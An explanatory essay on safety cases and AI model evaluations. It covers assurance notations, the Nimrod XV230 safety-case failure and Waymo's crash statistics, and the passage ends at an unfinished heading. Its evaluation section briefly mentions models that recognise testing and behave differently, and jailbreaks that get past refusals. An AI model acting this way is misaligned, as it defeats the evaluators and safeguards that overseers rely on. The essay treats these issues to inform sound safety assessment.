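# How safety cases and model evaluations are justified across different purposes and contexts

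## What a safety case and a model evaluation are

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and driverless cars. A model evaluation tests an AI model's behaviour to produce evidence about what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the protections around it work. In the last few years, AI developers, governments and academics have taken an interest in using evaluations as evidence in safety cases, which set out the reasoning from that evidence to a decision, such as whether to release a model.

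Connecting a model evaluation to a safety case is difficult because even a careful and correct evaluation can have little bearing on the decision at hand, and a well-organized safety case can rest on tests of the wrong thing. Much of this difficulty comes from the words "for a stated use" in the definition.

### Safe for what, and where

Many later writers borrow their wording for a safety case from British military procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires a contractor to produce a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The definition predates the current text, which is Issue 8. A UK government safety procedure quotes almost the same sentence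 from Issue 4.

The word "given" appears twice, and each time it ties the claim of safety to a system used by particular people, for a particular job, in particular surroundings. Without it, safety would look like a property of the system alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedures apply the same idea. Those who operate a system in service reassess its safety in their own context, and they may write a separate operating safety case where that context differs from the one the buyers had in mind. The standard also warns that a normal function, harmless where the designers expected it to run, can become a hazard when someone moves the system to a new environment.

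This part of the definition is harder to apply to AI models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the Ministry's idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They point out that many people will often use such a system in open-ended ways, which makes its setting very broad. Describing the "given environment" then mostly means stating who can access the model, how they access it, and which safeguards are switched on. This is less detailed than an engineer's description of a runway or a reactor hall, but it still matters, because a model offered through a monitored paid service needs a different argument from the same model released as a free download.

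The UK Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, and it counts only harm to people. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. The risk that remains after the contractor has applied its safety measures is called residual risk. The Ministry's criterion is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The people responsible must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost, and must keep reducing a tolerable one until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The contractor writes the safety argument, but only an "accountable person", someone with the authority to take safety decisions and answer for them, may judge the residual risk tolerable and accept it.

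### Claims, arguments, evidence

Suppose a pharmacy wants an AI model to draft replies to customers' questions about repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist reads every draft before it goes out. The danger is that a customer receives the wrong dose.

The top claim of the safety case would be roughly that the drafting tool is acceptably safe for answering repeat-prescription questions at this pharmacy, with a pharmacist approving each reply. The argument is that someone can come to harm only if the model writes a wrong dose and the pharmacist misses it. That gives two smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the first, the pharmacy runs the model on 2,000 old questions and finds 6 wrong doses, a rate of 0.3%. For the second, it plants 100 wrong doses among the drafts, and the pharmacists catch 97, so they miss 3%.

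If the two failures are independent, the chance that a wrong dose gets through is 0.003 × 0.03 = 0.00009, or about one reply in 11,000. At 200 questions a week, that is roughly one wrong dose a year. These rates come from small counts, so the true rates could be much higher. The 95% confidence intervals run up to about 0.65% for the model and 8.5% for the pharmacists, and if both rates were that high, about six wrong doses would get through each year. The evidence therefore suggests a residual risk of one to six wrong doses a year, but whether a pharmacy should accept that risk is a separate judgment.

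Engineers commonly draw such an argument in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed the first, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s, and its reference text is now the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim, and a safety case as one kind of "assurance case", a category that also includes cases for security. The second notation comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard, whose short guide, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, describes its three basic elements. A claim is a statement that people can assess as true or false, an argument explains the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence is a reference to a document such as a reliability analysis. GSN has more kinds of box, which Adelard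 also describes. They include a "solution", which is GSN's word for a reference to evidence, and an "assumption", which is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support.

| In the pharmacy example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool is acceptably safe for this use" | Claim | Goal |
| "Harm needs two failures, so consider each" | Argument | Strategy |
| Report on the 2,000 test questions | Evidence | Solution |
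| One pharmacy, a pharmacist approving each reply | Notes attached to the claim | Context |
| "Next year's questions will resemble last year's" | A claim marked as an assumption | Assumption |

The choice between them is largely a matter of taste, but the claims need to be definite enough for someone to find them false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), summarising a more rigorous method called Assurance 2.0, ask for precise statements about the system and its environment. These can include numbers, for instance that a device fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. "Fewer than two wrong doses a year reach a customer" is precise enough, unlike "acceptably safe", though on the figures above the pharmacy could not yet claim it with much confidence.

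### Defeaters

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a traditional assurance case as a positive argument, in which reasoning steps based on evidence and assumptions support a top claim. Its weakness is that people who start from the conclusion tend to collect evidence that supports it, a danger that the official review of the crash of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft discussed at length.

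A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The writers or reviewers record defeaters in the case itself and then try to answer them. In the GSN vocabulary that the German research institute fortiss published, a defeater can challenge any element of the argument, including its context and assumptions.

The pharmacy's case is open to several doubts. The pharmacists may have known that someone had planted errors and read more carefully than usual, in which case the evidence understates how many errors they normally miss. More seriously, the calculation multiplies the model's error rate by the pharmacists' miss rate, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. They would not be if the model's mistakes are mostly plausible, such as a dose that looks right for a patient of that age, because a tired pharmacist will miss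 those too. The estimate of one in 11,000 would then be far too low. In the extreme case, where pharmacists miss every error the model makes, the rate would be 3 in 1,000, or about thirty wrong doses a year.

The pharmacy could answer the first doubt by repeating the trial without warning anybody, and the second by planting errors that the model had actually made. If it can do neither, it should weaken the claim. Some practitioners build the whole case around such doubts. They list every reason they can think of why the top claim might be false, then try to eliminate each one. This method is called eliminative argumentation, and an obvious limit is that the list may be incomplete.

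The UK Ministry of Defence uses the related term "counter-evidence" for evidence that could refute a safety claim, and it requires contractors to use engineering methods capable of finding it. A defeater is broader, because it can be a doubt that no evidence yet supports. For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) go further in *Safety Cases*, recommending that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case so that someone is responsible for arguing the other side.

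### What a model evaluation is

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines a model evaluation broadly, as any arrangement that takes in a model and produces something by which people can judge it. In practice this usually means a set of test data and one or more metrics. The paper's point about the word "good" parallels the Ministry's use of "given". Whether a model is good depends on its purpose, just as whether a drinking glass is good depends on whether a toddler will drink from it or an employee will use it to impress the boss.

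People often blur together scores, findings and safety claims when they report evaluations, and the pharmacy example shows how they differ. "Six wrong doses in 2,000" is a score. It describes what happened on one occasion, with one version of the model and one set of questions. "This model gets the dose wrong in between one and seven replies per thousand, on questions of this kind" is a finding. Getting from the score to the finding requires an argument that the sample was fair, that the marking was right, and that the test measured what its makers said it measured (which researchers call construct validity). "The tool is safe enough for this pharmacy" is a safety claim. It also depends on much that the test didn't cover, including the pharmacist's check, the harm a wrong dose does, and the number of such errors that someone is prepared to tolerate. If the same model were put in a phone app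 with no pharmacist, the score and the finding would stay the same, but the safety claim would no longer be supported.

Researchers often don't justify even the step from a score to a finding. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing, published between 2017 and 2021. All but five included a model evaluation. Most reported single figures without error bars, and few examined the model's mistakes.

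Evaluations also differ in what they test, which determines how to interpret their results. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform a task, an effort called elicitation. If the model fails, the result is reassuring only in proportion to that effort. A model may score zero because it declines to help with a dangerous task, and a careless reader will mistake that for inability. Clymer and colleagues want testers to pick "proxy tasks", easier stand-ins for the harmful act, and to show that the model fails at them even after training meant to make it succeed.

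A tendency test measures what a model does of its own accord across a wide range of situations, so pushing it hard to produce a behaviour would invalidate the result. The test situations may not represent real use, and a few thousand trials may never include the rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

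To test safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access, testers act as attackers and try to get round them. The result depends on how their effort compares with that of real attackers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Evaluators may well spend less effort looking for them than all users combined will after release.

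### Neighbouring documents

Developers publish several kinds of documents that look like safety cases or evaluations but aren't quite either. A benchmark table, for example, reports evaluation results but contains no claim about safety, and it often lacks the detail needed to draw a finding from a score.

A system card is the long document that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new model. It usually contains many evaluations, but whether it also contains a safety case depends on how the company uses them. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must explain in a safety case why the information presented is enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices the developer followed does not qualify. They apply the same rule to safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set thresholds (levels of capability at which the company must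 do more). A developer that shows its model falls below its own threshold must also show why staying below that threshold keeps the risk acceptable.

A red-team report records an evaluation in which people tried to make the system misbehave, and it can serve as evidence in a safety case. In Buhl and colleagues' example case, an external red team's report is one of five items of evidence. One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that it has none.

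A safety audit, as the UK Ministry of Defence uses the term, is instead an independent examination of whether people did the safety work they had planned and whether the plan was suitable. Auditors can find every procedure in order even when the machine is dangerous. They may well read the safety case, but the contractor remains responsible for its argument.

### What evaluations are for

The same test can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta for documenting evaluations in a standard form, distinguishes four purposes. Developers who are improving a model want fast tests that show in detail where it goes wrong, and care less about the absolute score. Buyers choosing between models want standard conditions and clear differences, on tasks close to their own. Researchers want a test that measures the intended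 property and that others can repeat, even if the answer has no immediate use. People deciding whether a system is ready for use want wide coverage of the ways it can fail, especially the rare and serious ones. *Eval Factsheets* calls this last purpose deployment, but the older engineering term "assurance" fits better here because the decision may also be about training a model or keeping it in service.

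These needs conflict. A test quick enough for engineers to run every night cannot also be a slow search for rare disasters, and a standard test meant for every buyer will not meet the specific needs of a pharmacy. The worked examples in *Eval Factsheets* show how far a well-known benchmark can fall short of assurance. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, became a common measure of coding ability. On its factsheet, Bordes and colleagues note that it does not test security and is unsuitable for judging production code. A high score helped researchers compare models in 2021, but it never justified letting a model write a hospital's software.

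### Four kinds of argument

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues offered an early account of the types of argument a safety case for advanced AI could use, and their names for these types are still in use. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, even if it or its users tried. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument is that AI advisers whose credibility has already been established judge the system to be safe.

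They expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in that order as systems grew more powerful, since each applies when the one before it no longer holds. They also listed sixteen concrete arguments and rated them for practicality, strength and how well they would scale to very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

### Questions to put to any case

To judge a safety case or evaluation, a reader needs to know what decision it informs, what it claims and who it is for. The decision may be whether to fly an aircraft, release a model or start a training run, though a research measurement may not inform any decision. The claim may be about a model, a model with its safeguards, or a whole service that includes people. The audience matters because a case that satisfies the developer's own engineers may leave out most of what an outsider would need. Buhl and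 colleagues describe a typical process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator decides.

The reader can then ask what the evidence is and what standard it must meet. Standards vary so much that evidence that easily meets one may fall far short of another. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to one in ten million per year. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. Both figures are illustrations, and the two papers define the bad outcome differently, but for a one-year deployment the figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

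The last question is how long the claim holds. The UK Ministry of Defence expects contractors to keep a safety case up to date for the life of the contract. Clymer and colleagues limit theirs to a "deployment window", after which evaluators must reassess the system. Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and require a new case once improvements have used up that margin. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that many organisations build on a model that another company owns and can change without telling them, a difficulty that aircraft makers seldom face. After such a change, the pharmacy's results on its 2,000 test questions would apply to a model it no longer uses.

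## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

### From fixed rules to arguments

Britain first required safety cases in its nuclear industry, under a licensing law of 1965. Most safety law at the time consisted of detailed rules for particular trades. Regulators wrote these rules after accidents and specified exactly what firms had to do about known dangers. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, explains that regulators lacked the resources to keep such rules up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and let firms work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but they spread through the high-risk industries as a way for firms to show they had met the goals.

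The requirement for safety cases spread to offshore oil after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and his recommendations led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. Further regulations extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

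Under these regimes the operator, who knows the system best, has to find the dangers and argue that it controls them. A regulator then judges the argument. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this is enough for airlines because commercial flying takes place in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may be given a new job in a hostile place, so someone has to make a single argument that covers the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings.

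### "As low as reasonably practicable", with numbers

The argument must show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the criterion from the previous section. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) lets an employer weigh a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it, but the employer may stop reducing the risk only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

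Suppose engineers estimate that a fleet of aircraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill a crew of ten. Over the 20 years the fleet has left, that comes to 0.001 × 10 × 20 = 0.2 expected deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the hazard is worth £400,000. The operator should certainly buy a fire-suppression system that costs £300,000, and probably one that costs £800,000, since a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could reasonably refuse one that costs £20 million, but somewhere between those last two prices it has to use its judgment.

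This calculation depends on the estimated chance of a fire. If the engineers had put it at 1 in 100,000, removing the hazard would have been worth only £4,000, and the £300,000 system would have looked like a waste of money. An operator that underestimates a danger can therefore seem justified in not fixing it.

### The fire

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the RAF, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan, it caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no suppression system.

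The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to look into the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traces the fire to design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages. Around 1969, Hawker Siddeley ran a duct for very hot air through a compartment next to a fuel tank. Around 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system that drew on this duct, and around 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. During refuelling, fuel could now overflow from a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep back in near the duct.

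Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from this overflow, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. If he was right about the overflow, XV230 caught fire while every part was working as designed. Some uncertainty remains because most of the wreckage disappeared after a hurried examination of the crash site. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the cause "will never finally be determined". Haddon-Cave had no doubt, however, that the hot duct lit the fuel.

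### A hazard that stayed open

By then the Nimrod had a safety case, produced between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, the Ministry's own Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, said BAE Systems charged several hundred thousand pounds for its work. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew of it.

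The working record behind a safety case is a hazard log, which lists each thing that could go wrong and the measures meant to control it. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells staff to close and mark a hazard when it is no longer relevant, but never to delete it. An open hazard therefore still needs work. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both.

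At this stage, the record correctly showed that nobody had finished assessing H73. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was complete, and the Review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's project team did not read them carefully either. It then settled the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said an explosion in that compartment was graded "improbable".

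Some of the statements behind such ratings were false. The Military Aviation Authority sets out the main ones, which the table compares with the real aircraft.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning |
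| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak a fortnight |

At a rate of one leak per million flying hours, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would average one leak a century. Any mechanic at Kinloss could have pointed out the mistake, and any crew member could have explained when the duct was hot.

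The safety case did not mention the overflow route. This was a zonal hazard, one that arises from where parts sit in relation to each other, even if each part is sound. Such hazards are hard to deal with on old aircraft. According to a paper from the AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, many types entered service before zonal analysis became an established technique, and later modifications can invalidate the analyses that do exist. But the Nimrod hazard could have been found without zonal analysis, because fuel had already escaped from that valve during refuelling in earlier service, and fuel running along the fuselage was known to get back in through joints further aft.

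### "Safe anyway"

According to Haddon-Cave, all this happened because almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. On that view, an open hazard is only unfinished paperwork, and a reviewer can save time by skipping the reports without adding any risk.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it can support only a limited claim. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire, a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of hours, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below one fire in 100,000 hours. For a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year, that limit is equivalent to one fire every ten years. Such a record can show that a catastrophe is not common, but not that it is improbable in the sense an aircraft engineer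 needs.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if the later hours resemble the earlier ones, and the Nimrod's did not. The refuelling equipment that made the overflow possible was only about 17 years old in 2006. The RAF had been using the fleet much harder since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and kept extending its retirement date as the aircraft wore out. *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides by Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on system safety, gives both mistakes as general reasons why safety work fails. People assume that a system stays the same throughout its life, and success changes how they perceive risk.

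The record was not clean either. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks since the 1970s, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the Review, this should have been a "wake up call". The people who relied on 30 years of service counted the absence of a disaster but left out the leaks from those same years. Their own maintenance records contained defeaters, in the sense used in the previous section, but they did not treat them as reasons to doubt the claim.

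In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave also describes outside pressures. The Ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years while reorganising itself. In 1998, a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness had warned that too few people were trying to keep up too much flying, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the project team told Haddon-Cave that he had sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepts that this partly explains the failures on the safety case, but does not excuse them.

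### Does arguing for safety invite the error?

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning extensive documentation that reassured people without making anybody safer. He found the same weakness in military safety cases generally. They argued that a platform was safe without examining why it might not be, so they tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram method described earlier. The top box contains the claim that the system is safe, and everything below is there to support that claim. He had seen charts yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

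Leveson argues that the method itself is at fault, because asking engineers to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for a conclusion already reached. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case also draws the regulator into the same mindset as those who present the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary.

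Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace, which has no safety-case regime, don't suffer from the same bias. A later message in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) restates Leveson's claim as a comparison: people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe under a safety-case regime than under one where they tick off specific protective measures.

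The Nimrod shows how badly the bias can damage a safety case, but it can't settle that comparison. Manufacturers introduced the three design flaws in 1969, 1979 and 1989, all before military aircraft needed a safety case, and the older airworthiness rules had failed to catch them for decades. The safety case was another chance to find the danger, but it also failed to do so. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had made this safety case, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable". *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, a page from the MIT Energy Initiative, goes too far in claiming that the inquiry counted safety cases among the main causes of the crash.

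### Risk cases

He recommended keeping the safety case but renaming it a "Risk Case", to remind the people writing it that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. It would be short, and the services or their regulator would write it themselves instead of paying a contractor. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. Following John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, he wanted the writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where more work was needed.

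The Ministry reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper adds that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, whereas a more recent suggestion is that AI regulators should read one of each. Current Ministry guidance still uses the term "safety case", which the Military Aviation Authority still defines as an argument that a system is safe.

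The name "risk case" might not have helped much. By 2005 the Nimrod project already had a list of rated risks, and a rating of "Tolerable" is itself a claim that a risk is under control. The false statement about fire suppression would have fitted just as well into a risk case. Haddon-Cave's other proposals addressed the cause more directly, and some survive in another form. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told MPs how the government would create a military aviation authority, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Today the commander responsible for operating an aircraft in service owns its safety case, and the authority, which is organisationally separate, regulates it.

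### Upkeep and challenge

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept Leveson's concern about confirmation bias as credible, but say that some other objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only produce a safety case at the end of development. Properly done, the work starts before the design is fixed and continues until the system is scrapped. Kelly describes three stages. A preliminary case shows how the project will meet its safety requirements, an interim case shows that the initial design reflects them, and an operational case, just before the system enters service, shows that the finished system meets them. After that, the owner has to review the case as the system or its use changes. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI mostly leave out this through-life work.

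A safety case started late risks becoming what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case". If its writers discover a serious flaw after the design is complete, a redesign may cost too much, and they are left explaining why the flaw is acceptable. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began about 30 years too late to influence the original design. McDermid and Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct, for an old aircraft, the case that should have been written when it was new. They would begin with how people operate the aircraft now and look for inadequate controls.

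The other half of the defence is that somebody must challenge the case. Kelly argues that a safety case regime needs people skilled at criticising arguments as well as making them, and that organisations often forget the critics. This is a fair answer to Leveson only if the critics actually challenge the case, but the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off its safety case. Auditors might not have done better, because Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to check the process and not the substance.

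People can maintain or challenge a safety case only if they can read it. The full safety case for the Nimrod was accessible from one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester, while the RAF crews who could have corrected it were at Kinloss, in the north of Scotland.

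## How driverless taxi safety is shown from road records

Like the people who trusted the Nimrod, driverless taxi companies argue from past operation. Their advantage is that ordinary crashes are common enough to count, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Waymo claims that its taxis have fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would over the same distance in the same areas, and outsiders can check this against crash reports. Waymo reports on its *Safety Impact* page that it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

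### The roads the claim covers

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, such as certain districts, types of road, weather and speeds. It corresponds to the "given environment" in the definition of a safety case. Waymo's cars are "Level 4" on the industry's automation scale, meaning they do all the driving within this domain and need no human ready to take over.

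The human crashes used for comparison should come from the same kinds of roads and conditions in which the driverless cars operate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied the years 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways. Human drivers in the same areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways, so the researchers excluded those crashes and the corresponding miles. Waymo's own comparison still covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no evidence about driving on icy freeways.

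### How far a car must go without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

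p ≈ 3/n

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied to cars the rule that the previous section applied to the Nimrod's flying hours. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

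The minimum is 275 million miles, and a single death on the way would raise it to about 435 million. The test is hard to pass even for a fleet twice as safe as human drivers, which would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was 20% below the human one. For injuries, which are far more common, the equivalent distance was 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

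These distances depend on what one counts. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. On the blog's figures, 32,166 crashes caused 35,091 deaths, which would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. But a taxi company's record counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, and human crashes often involve two or more vehicles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Measured against that rate, about 136 million miles would be enough.

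Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance RAND's test requires, but the test also requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a comparison of deaths alone to reach statistical significance.

### Building the human baseline

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo applies the same methods to a longer record on its page.

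Crash data for driverless taxis and human drivers are not directly comparable. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included even slight contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers, however, don't tell the police about many of their crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that are recorded more reliably in both sets of data: injuries, serious injuries or deaths, and airbag deployments.

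To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers use police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates, and include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Federal estimates suggest that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers raise the human injury figure. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.

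Researchers comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers must also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the number of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

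### The results

Waymo's page gives these figures for crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. The second column shows how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
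| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including those not listed | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects the size of the overall reduction, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Kusano and colleagues also found the largest reduction at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

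Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. This corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Treating the human figure as exact gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, probably because the other driver causes most of them. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo and 2 in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle. They estimate that Waymo's cars get rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

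Teoh and colleagues provide a partly independent check, though it had not yet been peer-reviewed. They read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than adjusting the human figures upwards. They excluded 78% of the incidents, across all companies, as too minor. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met the standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Their judgments were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars.

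The two approaches differ most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis work. Even against their much lower baseline, Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%. The finding that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore seems well supported, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the baseline.

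Some comparisons remain too uncertain to use. The IIHS study found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Both studies also depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies release little or no such data, so researchers can compare the types of crash their vehicles have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but not how often they crash. Given these limits, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) qualifies its favourable verdict with "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal monitoring.

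### Is the average driver the right comparison?

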